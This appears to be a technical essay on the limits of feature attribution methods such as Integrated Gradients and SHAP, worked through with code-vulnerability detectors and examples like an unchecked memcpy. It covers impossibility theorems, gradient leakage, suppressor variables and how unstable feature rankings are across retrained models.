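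One of their experiments does show an error in Integrated Gradients. They trained a recurrent network to 98.94% accuracy on sequences whose first three numbers all carried the class label. Integrated Gradients gave the third number a score of about 0.2, but replacing that number with noise changed none of the predictions on a million test sequences, so the network did not rely on it. The average causal effect was correctly 0 for the third number, but it was less convincing for the other two. It was higher for the second number than for the first, 0.72 to 0.48, although noise in the second changed only 9 predictions and noise in the first changed 1,956.

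### Two detectors with identical scores

Suppose a detector looks for two suspicious calls. Let $x_1 = 1$ if a function calls `recv`, which reads data from a network, and let $x_2 = 1$ if it calls `memcpy`. One detector raises its output only when both calls are present, and another does so when either is:

$$f_{\text{AND}} = x_1 x_2, \qquad f_{\text{OR}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

Both detectors give 1 for a function that contains both calls and 0 for the baseline $(0, 0)$. The AND detector is the product from the previous section, where Integrated Gradients gave each input 0.5. For the OR detector, the slope for each input falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the straight line from the baseline. The slope averages 0.5, so each call again gets a score of 0.5.

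| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, each call | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, each call | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output on removing one call | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output on removing both calls | 1 | 1 |

Both detectors produce the same map, with the two calls equally dark. Deleting either call clears the AND detector's flag. Deleting only `memcpy` doesn't clear the OR detector's flag, because `recv` is enough to trigger it. Neither call alone causes the OR detector's prediction, but the two together do. The same thing happened with the variant of `read_name` that had two unchecked copies, where repairing one left the other.

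The scores of 0.5 are calculated correctly, because completeness requires them to add up to 1 and symmetry requires them to be equal. SHAP, a popular method based on a rule from cooperative game theory, gives the same scores. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. For AND, the first call added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. For OR the order is reversed, so each call averages 0.5 in both cases.

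The gradients match the effect of removing one call, which Cheng and colleagues term the model intervention effect. They match only because each function is linear in each input when the other is fixed. A curved function would break the match, as saturation did earlier. For the OR detector, two gradients of zero could suggest that neither call affects the output, even though together they account for all of it. The three removal effects (one for each call and one for the pair) cannot generally be recovered from two scores. With $n$ features, there are $2^n - 1$ such effects but only $n$ scores.

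### An impossibility theorem

Scores can mislead even without interactions like these, when a model uses only one feature.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete. They are also linear, in the sense that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no method with these two properties can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in an input feature.

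The setup is a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output behaves as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, with the other features fixed. The user sees the attribution scores and decides between two candidate behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", by any rule, including one that involves chance. Specificity is the worst-case probability of choosing the first candidate over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of choosing the second over all models for which that one is true.

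Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. Someone who always answers "falling" gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Guessing thus always gives a total of 1, and the theorem says that complete and linear scores can't improve on it:

$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the interval in question, so a single baseline point must lie outside it. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that match either candidate inside the interval and consist of two straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

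The proof is fairly simple if we consider models that depend on feature $j$ alone. For these models, completeness and linearity require the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The function's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its value at the baseline, so we can keep any local behaviour, change the function between the input and the baseline, and produce any score we like.

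Here are three functions of one feature $t$, whose outputs we can think of as logits. The baseline is $t = 0$ and the input is $t = 1$. The function $h$ rises as $3t$ until $t = 0.5$ and then falls as $2 - t$.

| $t$ | $f(t) = t$ | $h(t)$ | $k(t) = 2 - t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
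| **Score at $t = 1$** | **1** | **1** | **−1** |
| **Slope at $t = 1$** | **1** | **−1** | **−1** |

The functions $f$ and $h$ get the same score, but slightly increasing the feature raises one and lowers the other. The functions $h$ and $k$ are identical for $t \ge 0.5$, yet their scores have opposite signs. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing a feature increases the output. The output can also depend on a feature whose score is zero.

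This worst-case result rules out a guarantee based on the scores alone, but ordinary training may rarely produce functions like $h$. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways. First, they take a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and show that under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ for between a quarter and a half of the models.

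They then trained networks on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds, moved single features of 20 test examples by up to 10% of the feature's range, and recorded how the output changed. They tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, no method did much better than chance.

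I would give the image results little weight, since a single pixel seldom matters much to an image classifier. None of the datasets contained code, and moving a feature by a tenth of its range is a different experiment from deleting a line of code. But the results do suggest that the theorem matters for more than contrived functions.

### What escapes the theorem, and what to do instead

If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and all of these methods recover its behaviour. The gradient is another exception when the change is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can perfectly separate models that respond to a sufficiently small change from models that barely do. Complete and linear methods still can't, because their scores depend on a distant baseline. Methods that lack completeness, such as gradient times input, also fall outside the theorem, but they can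 still be wrong, as gradient times input was in the saturation example.

A complete and linear score also gives the exact effect of replacing a feature with its baseline value if the model has no interactions. For the function $h$, a score of 1 means that setting $t$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, but reading the score as a slope would be a mistake. When features interact, the score doesn't give the effect of the replacement either, as the AND and OR detectors show.

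Choosing a different axiomatic method is unlikely to help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms, completeness and linearity among them, tend to lead to similar attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something more direct: decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model on altered inputs until you know it. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least $\epsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of the input, for a model whose slope never exceeds $L$. With $n$ randomly placed queries, one can get a specificity of 1 and

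$$\text{Sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in the feature and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

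Questions about deleting code initially take less compute, because each deletion needs only one run. The function `read_name` has seven lines, so there are 7 single deletions, 21 pairs, and 127 combinations of any size. Running these is enough to distinguish an AND from an OR. A function of 100 lines has 4,950 pairs, which is few enough to test, but more than $10^{30}$ combinations, so someone has to choose which combinations to try.

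Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, used a search algorithm to find small sets of tokens that would preserve a text classifier's confidence when kept, or reduce it when removed. The algorithm tried many candidate sets on the model and improved the best ones step by step. On six datasets, with the same computing budget for each method, it was the only one that consistently beat a random search. Integrated Gradients and LIME did not, as one would expect if their scores measure something other than the effect of removing tokens.

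Even direct queries give evidence only about the model queried. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they rise and fall together in the data. Suppose that `malloc` and `free` nearly always occur in the same functions. One training run may produce a detector that responds mainly to `malloc`, and another may produce an equally accurate detector that responds mainly to `free`. A single ranking for both detectors must then be wrong about one detector or leave the two calls unranked. If a highlight moves after a team retrains its detector, the cause of the prediction may have changed too.

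### Highlights where the signal might have been

Even the gradient, which exactly measures how sensitive the output is to very small changes in the input, can highlight parts of an input that the current prediction doesn't need. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that parts of an input with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

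For their first test, DiffROAR, they ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. They made one copy of the dataset that kept only the top $k$% of pixels and another that kept only the bottom $k$%, with the rest set to zero. Then they trained a new model on each copy and compared the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

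A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label. Random rankings give zero on average. The original model might fail on blanked images simply because it was never trained on any, and training new models avoids this problem.

The value varied by dataset. It was positive for small networks that classified photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, it was about the same as for random rankings. For larger networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs, it was negative for $k$ below 40%, meaning that the pixels the gradient ranked lowest were more useful than those it ranked highest.

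Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, which reveals something about the original model only if both models learn the same features. They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other, in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, always contains the same kind of square patch, which carries no information about the class.

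```
   image A          image B
  ┌─────────┐      ┌─────────┐
  │ digit 0 │      │  patch  │
  ├─────────┤      ├─────────┤
  │  patch  │      │ digit 1 │
  └─────────┘      └─────────┘
```

The trained models were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the models' gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. They attribute it to the gradient marking places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained models on images with the digit always on top, and the highlight on the null block disappeared.

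The model $f = x_1 + x_2$ illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the signal is a 1 in either position, with a 0 in the other. At the input $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, which is as large at the empty position as at the one containing the signal, because increasing either input would raise the output. Shah and colleagues prove something similar for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In their simplified dataset, the signal appears at one position in the first half of the input, and the second half never contains anything useful. There is a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin and whose gradient is equally large at every position in the first half and zero in the second. Its gradient therefore distinguishes positions that are sometimes useful from positions that never are, but it can't identify the one that matters in the present input.

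The leaked highlight correctly shows what a small change at that position would do, but it is a mistake to read it as showing that the model used that position. Something similar might explain the high score on line 4 of `read_name`. If unchecked copies can occur anywhere in a function, a detector may be sensitive at every position where one could appear, and the gradient at `log_debug` could partly measure what would happen if that call became more like `memcpy`. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the leak from our two-input model because the empty position contains a 0, but that reason doesn't apply to code, since a line of code is never a row of zeros.

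Shah and colleagues found much better results with adversarially trained models. At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most increases the penalty, and the model trains on the altered image. These models' gradients highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. Their DiffROAR values were positive on all four datasets and grew as the training allowed larger changes.

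Later work has confirmed the leak and complicated the cure. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, reproduced it with Integrated Gradients, so it isn't peculiar to raw gradients. They measured leakage as the overall size of the scores in the null block:

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy under attack (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
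|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 73.57 | 99.12 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 3.461 | 83.46 | 94.56 |
| Adversarial, one-step search | 3.324 | 87.48 | 99.02 |
| Adversarial, repeated search | 2.313 | 92.75 | 98.97 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 2.259 | 85.41 | 93.05 |

Penalising large gradients and training with a one-step search both made the model harder to fool, but they hardly reduced leakage. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness to attack is not enough to suppress it. Training with a repeated search, the kind Shah and colleagues used, reduced leakage by 37%. However, the leakage measure doesn't compare the null block with the digit, so a model whose scores are smaller everywhere would also appear to leak less.

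Adversarial training may help by making a model less sensitive to tiny changes that take an image off the manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images occupy. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves that a model's gradient points along this manifold exactly to the extent that the model ignores such changes. It also proves that the gradients of an ideal classifier mark only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. Adversarial training seems to push real models in this direction. In one comparison, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) found that the fraction of the gradient along the manifold was 0.68 for an adversarially trained model and 0.31 for a standard one.

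Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients looked more like the image's meaningful features as robustness increased, but less so once the model also became insensitive to changes that matter, at which point its accuracy fell sharply. They don't have a full theory of why robust training has this effect, and their account explains little when every part of the input is relevant to the label. It also isn't obvious what the equivalent of a small change to a pixel would be in code. If a team retrains its detector to get cleaner maps, those maps explain the new detector, not why the old one flagged `read_name`.

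### Deletion can create unnatural code

Deleting tokens and running the detector again avoids leakage and the worst problems with baselines. This intervenes on the model's input, so any change in the output is a real effect of the deletion. That change is less certain evidence about the role of the deleted tokens, because the remaining code may be unlike anything in the detector's training data.

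Some edits to `read_name` show how differently deletions can turn out:

| Edit | What remains |
|---|---|
| Delete line 4, `log_debug(...)` | Ordinary code |
| Delete line 3, `char name[32]` | Code that doesn't compile, because `name` is undeclared |
| Delete only the token `memcpy` | `(name, packet, len);`, which is legal C but does nothing |
| Delete line 5, `memcpy(...)` | A function that passes on an array it never filled |
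| Replace line 4 with padding tokens | Padding in the middle of a function, where training had it only at the end |

The result of deleting line 5 is especially hard to interpret. The deletion removes the overflow, but `store_name` then receives uninitialised memory and may read past the end of the array if `len` is over 32. If the detector still flags the function, its prediction may not depend on `memcpy`, or it may be detecting a different bug.

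Natural language has the same difficulty. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes that removing "is" from "This movie is great" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and that neutral replacements such as padding or a zero embedding can also take the input outside the range of the training data. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a replacement deletes the original information, as the experimenter intended, but it can also "spoof" the model by supplying misleading information. A fall from 0.91 to 0.38 after an edit could come from either effect.

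One objection to deletion is that we can't tell whether the output fell because information was removed or because the input became strange. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, since replacing the tokens changed the output. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. If we train a classifier on single words from a dictionary of positive and negative terms, we might explain each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The model never saw the mask during this training, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights and the engineers' choice of settings. That arbitrary response then becomes part of every explanation. I find this persuasive, and it suggests repeating deletion tests on detectors trained from several random seeds as a check.

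A more natural replacement would avoid strange inputs. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) proposes hiding a token and using a language model, given the code on both sides, to generate a plausible replacement. For `memcpy`, it might generate `memmove`, another function that copies bytes. The resulting line is ordinary code, but it has the same overflow. If the detector's output stays the same, it doesn't depend on the exact word `memcpy`, but it may still depend on the copy.

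Fitting the surroundings and removing a feature's information are both reasonable demands on a replacement, but they conflict. A replacement that fits its surroundings tends to restore the information we meant to remove, because it depends partly on those surroundings. *Finding Structure in Language Models* describes the opposing causal argument that removing a feature is an intervention and should therefore break the link between that feature and the rest of the input. But breaking the link also produces undeclared variables and calls with no name. Averaging over many replacements, as some methods do, makes the result depend less on any single odd choice but does not settle which kind of replacement to draw.

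Hase and colleagues propose training models on inputs with deleted tokens. They add a second version of each training example, with most of its tokens removed at random and the original label kept. On their six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much less erratic when tokens were missing. The method would need some care with code, because if the random removal deletes the unchecked copy and the example is still labeled "vulnerable", the detector learns to flag functions by the remaining tokens.

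## Can a score be right about the model and still mark something unrelated to the truth?

A feature can make a model's predictions more accurate even if it is statistically unrelated to the target. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps by cancelling noise in another feature. An attribution method that highlights a suppressor is right about the model, but a reader who takes the highlight as a clue to the correct answer is misled. The theorem on complete and linear scores concerned a different problem, mistakes about the model itself.

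Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and the size of the breakfast has nothing to do with which ones.

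A good model still needs the breakfast as an input. Suppose the reading is 140. If $C$ is 30, a healthy patient would average 97 and a diabetic one 137, so the probability of diabetes is over 99.9%. If $C$ is 100, the averages are 125 and 165, and the probability is about 2%. A bigger breakfast lowers the predicted risk because it explains the high reading, but it doesn't protect anyone from diabetes.

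Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which makes glucose a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it. The two causes are independent across all patients but become related among patients with the same glucose reading.

### Deriving the weights

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, use two even smaller examples. In the simpler one, $Y$ and $X_2$ are independent and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. A linear model of the two features computes

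$$w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 = w_1Y + (w_2 - w_1)X_2$$

This equals $Y$ in every case only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = w_1$, so both weights are 1, even though $X_2$ alone contains no information about $Y$.

The other example has noise that the model can't remove completely. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the features are $X_1 = Y + H_1$ and $X_2 = H_2$. The noise terms $H_1$ and $H_2$ are Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. If the model computes $X_1 + vX_2$, the signal $Y$ comes through unchanged whatever $v$ is, and the noise has variance

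$$s_1^2 + 2v\,c\,s_1s_2 + v^2s_2^2$$

The noise is smallest at $v = -c\,s_1/s_2$, where its derivative with respect to $v$ is zero. For variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, $v$ is about $-1.01$. Rescaling the weights $(1, -1.01)$ to unit length gives 0.70 for the informative feature and $-0.71$ for the uninformative one.

The uninformative feature, $X_2$, thus gets the slightly larger weight. Including it cuts the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises the accuracy from about 87% to 97%, the best any classifier can do on these data. But a classifier that sees only $X_2$ is right half the time.

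### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues argue that most uses of attribution scores assume what they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are associated with the target:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of".

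Most popular methods lack it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many of them in the noisy example. Haufe and colleagues' list of methods that give importance to suppressors includes gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Shapley values, two versions of SHAP and counterfactual explanations. It also includes partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies, and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy.

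Suppose the input $(-0.2, -1)$ has true label $+1$. The informative feature alone points to the wrong class, but the model's output is $0.70 \times (-0.2) + (-0.71) \times (-1) = 0.57$, which is positive and therefore correct.

| Method | Score for $X_1$ (informative) | Score for $X_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline; SHAP with interventional averaging | −0.14 | 0.71 |
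| SHAP with conditional averaging | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Pattern | positive | 0 |

The second row accurately describes the arithmetic, since the model would have chosen the wrong class without the suppressor. Tests of fidelity, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model, would also support it. One such test, pixel flipping, removes highlighted features and measures how much performance drops. Removing $X_2$ lowers performance, so the test counts the highlight as correct.

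Pattern, the method in the last row, measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output. The optimal weights cancel the shared noise, so the output does not vary with $X_2$ and the covariance is zero. Pattern can detect this because it uses the data as well as the model. The weights alone are not enough because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, the same weights would mean that the model was combining two separate pieces of evidence if the two features were independent.

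The statistical association property is too strict as a general test of importance, however, as an "exclusive or" shows. Suppose a function is faulty if it calls `lock` without `unlock` or `unlock` without `lock`, and each call appears independently in half of all functions. Half the functions with `lock` are faulty, and so are half of those without it. The same is true of `unlock`. A method with the property must therefore give both calls a score of zero, although together they determine whether the function is faulty. Martin and Haufe try to show the same problem with a target that is the product of two random bits, but each bit is associated with the product.

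### Does the model use a suppressor?

One defence of the standard methods is that they are meant to describe the model, and the model uses $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues reply that their examples call into question what "using a feature" means. When $X_1 = Y - X_2$, the optimal output is statistically independent of $X_2$, and they say intervening on $X_2$ would not change that output. Similarly, a hiring model might put weight on an applicant's sex only to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

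Whether this reply works depends on where the intervention takes place. If someone changes $X_2$ in the world, $X_1$ moves by the same amount in the opposite direction and the output does not change. But the output changes by one unit for every unit of $X_2$ if someone changes only the $X_2$ value fed to the model. Deleting one token and leaving the others alone is this second kind of change. By the definition used so far, the suppressor is a cause of the prediction.

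The model's accuracy also depends on the suppressor continuing to track the noise. Suppose that after training, $X_2$ in the noisy example stops tracking the noise in $X_1$ but keeps the same variance. The model now adds noise where it used to remove it, and its accuracy drops to about 81%, below the 87% it could get from $X_1$ alone. A drop this large suggests that the model does use $X_2$.

Still, the reply refutes a common inference from the scores, that a feature the model uses must carry information about the label. A developer who makes this inference may see a harmless feature highlighted, conclude that the model has learned a bias, and remove the feature from the input. In the noisy example, removing the feature would lower accuracy by ten percentage points even after retraining.

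### What should replace a missing feature?

SHAP adds features one at a time, so it needs to know what the model would output with some features missing. A trained network can't leave an input blank. SHAP therefore averages the output over possible values of the missing features, and researchers disagree about which values to include. If $S$ is the set of features present and $\bar S$ the set of missing ones, the two main choices are

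$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The conditional version averages only over examples that share the values of the features present. The interventional version, also called marginal, draws the missing values from all examples, including those that don't match the features present.

Janzing and colleagues compare the two on a model that ignores one of its inputs. In terms of code, suppose that half of all functions call both `malloc` and `free`, the other half call neither, and the detector outputs 1 if it sees `malloc` and 0 otherwise. For a function with both calls:

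| Features present | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `malloc` only | 1 | 1 |
| `free` only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for `malloc`** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Score for `free`** | **0.25** | **0** |

The conditional method gives `free` half the credit, though the detector doesn't use it. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They treat the model's inputs as the causes of its output, and setting one input leaves the others with their usual distribution. The interventional average is the expected output after such an intervention, and computing it doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world. On this view, the interventional average, which the original SHAP proposal used as an approximation, is better than the conditional average it recommended.

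*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) argues that, with two features, the conditional score equals the average of two causal scores, one that assumes the first feature influences the second and one that assumes the reverse. The method in effect treats a correlation as two causal effects, at most one of which can be real unless the features influence each other.

The case for conditional averages is that indirect influence can matter. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite redlining, where a lender discriminates by neighbourhood. A model might never read an applicant's race but rely on a postcode that largely reveals it. The interventional score for race would then be zero, but the conditional score could be large, which an auditor looking for proxies would want to see. Conditional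 averages also avoid impossible inputs, such as Rozenfeld's example of someone under 16 with a driving licence.

Kumar and colleagues object to both choices. Exact conditional scores for $d$ features require $2^d$ different distributions, so in practice someone has to build a second model of how the features relate. The scores also depend on which redundant features are on the list. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if a function calls both `recv` and `malloc`, each of which appears independently in half of all functions. For a function with both calls, each call scores 0.375. If `free` is added to the list and always accompanies `malloc`, the score of `recv` rises to 0.417, while `malloc` and `free` get 0.167 each. The detector's output is the same for every real function, but `recv` now looks 2.5 times as important as `malloc`.

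Interventional scores depend on how the model handles combinations of features absent from its training data. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved fairly on the artificial inputs SHAP generates, so the scores concealed the discrimination.

An interventional score measures how the output changes when someone sets an input, so it suits a developer who wants to know what the detector responds to. A conditional score measures how much one learns about the output by observing a feature, so it suits an auditor who wants to know whether the flags track something the detector doesn't read directly, such as the project that a function came from. Rozenfeld reports a proposal to call the first "true to the model" and the second "true to the data", but still considers the conditional method unsound. That objection seems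 too strong if the auditor only wants to measure an association, though it is valid if anyone reads the score as an effect.

Neither kind of score explains the label, which is why both were substantial for the suppressor in the earlier table (0.71 and 0.37). Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, measures how much a feature reveals about the label after an intervention on the other features, and it correctly assigns breakfast no importance for diabetes. But it needs a causal diagram of the features, which would be hard to draw for the tokens of a program, and it explains the label rather than a particular detector's prediction.

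### One ranking for many models

As the previous section mentioned, correlated features also cause trouble when a team retrains its model. The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* rules out any ranking of such features that has all three of these properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model's scores put feature $j$ above feature $k$, so does the ranking.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model trained in the same way.
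- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the earlier sense, where scores add up to a change in output.)

The proof assumes that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, training can produce one model that scores $j$ higher and another that scores $k$ higher. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must put one of the features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model that scores $k$ higher. But then it isn't faithful to that model, which is a contradiction.

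The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, as part of a collection of 305 theorems and lemmas. The central theorem assumes only that the two disagreeing models exist. Some of the numerical results rely on additional axioms about how training works, and translating the work into Lean exposed two inconsistencies in an early version of those axioms. Lean can't establish whether a given team's training runs produce models that disagree, which has to be tested by experiment.

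To find out how common such disagreements are, the researchers trained 20 XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees, on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Since one unstable pair was enough, datasets with more correlated pairs had more chances to qualify. The unstable pair might not have included any important feature, so these figures don't show how often the top feature changes.

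Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between models. A loan dataset also had correlated features, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important, and no pair was unstable. On the cancer data, 87% of all feature pairs were unstable for small neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. SHAP's sampling error explains little of the networks' instability, since repeating the calculation on a single network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

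The proposed remedy is to train several models and average their scores, which gives up completeness. Two interchangeable features then get roughly equal scores. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1%. For the two tumour measurements, the rate was 45% with single models, 30% with averages of 25 models, and zero with averages of 50. The zero is weak evidence because the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 used the same models and had to give the same result.

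Averaged scores also describe a group of models rather than any one of them. If a deployed detector flagged a function because of `free`, and others trained the same way would have flagged it because of `malloc`, the average misdescribes the deployed detector. Averaging does not remove suppressors either. Every well-trained model in the noisy example puts a weight near $-0.71$ on the uninformative feature, so averaging leaves that feature's score almost unchanged.

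### From global rankings to one code sample

The survey ranked features by their average importance over many examples, whereas a programmer looks at the scores for one function. The three-step proof applies unchanged to that case. If two detectors rank two tokens of `read_name` in opposite orders, no single ranking of those tokens can be faithful to both. But a result about averages doesn't show that such detectors exist for that function, so this has to be shown separately.

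*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that scores for single examples are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones, because averaging over examples smooths out some of the variation between models. This assumes that the variation is roughly independent of the choice of example, and that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged. But the gap may be much larger than average for a particular function. If every detector reacts strongly to `memcpy` in `read_name` and barely to `len`, the order of the two features will be stable there even if it is unstable across the dataset.

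Tokens also differ from the columns of a table, because a column such as "tumour area" means the same thing in every row, while the fortieth token may be a bracket in one function and a variable in the next. The researchers acknowledge that their groups of correlated features don't correspond neatly to token positions. In a small test, they trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, five times to classify movie reviews and ranked words by attention weight, which is a poor guide to influence. Of the pairs of neighbouring words in their test sentences, 14.5% changed order in more than 10% of the models, and "not" and "bad" did so in 40%. With only five models, one disagreement was enough to pass the 10% threshold, and the researchers call the result preliminary. It is a reason to compare several detectors' maps of the same function, but it can't be used to estimate how often those maps will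 disagree.

### Suppressors, proxies and causes in code

A highlighted piece of code can be unrelated to the label, associated with it, or responsible for the vulnerability. Made-up examples show how each can arise.

For a suppressor, imagine a project in which every call to `log_packet` comes with a harmless `memcpy` that fills the log buffer. Vulnerable functions contain one more `memcpy`, which is unchecked. Four kinds of function are equally common:

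| `log_packet` calls | `memcpy` calls | Label | `memcpy` minus `log_packet` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (safe) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (vulnerable) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (safe) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (vulnerable) | 1 |

Half of the vulnerable functions call `log_packet`, and so do half of the safe ones, so the call alone doesn't predict the label. But a detector that only counts `memcpy` calls can't separate the vulnerable functions with one call from the safe ones. A detector that subtracts the number of `log_packet` calls from the number of `memcpy` calls classifies every function correctly. If someone deletes `log_packet` from the safe function in the third row and leaves its `memcpy`, this detector's output changes from 0 to 1, so an attribution method that highlights `log_packet` is right about the detector.

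A proxy is a feature that is associated with the label but doesn't make the code vulnerable. The call to `log_debug` in `read_name` is one if most training functions that contain it are labelled vulnerable, as in the earlier example of the carelessly written project. The statistical association property offers no protection here, since the association is real. (A later section covers proxies that researchers have measured in real detectors.)

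In the same function, the cause of the vulnerability is the unchecked copy on line 5. The three differ as follows:

| | Suppressor: `log_packet` | Proxy: `log_debug` | Cause: unchecked `memcpy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing it alter the prediction? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the detector responds to it |
| Is it associated with the label on its own? | No | Yes | Usually |
| Can changing it make the program safe? | No | No | Yes |

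An attribution map provides evidence only about the first row. Comparing how often a call appears in vulnerable and safe functions can distinguish a suppressor from a proxy, but it would miss pairs like `lock` and `unlock` that matter only in combination. To tell whether the highlighted code causes the overflow, a programmer has to change the program and test whether the overflow still happens.

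## How often do detectors' highlights fall on vulnerable lines?

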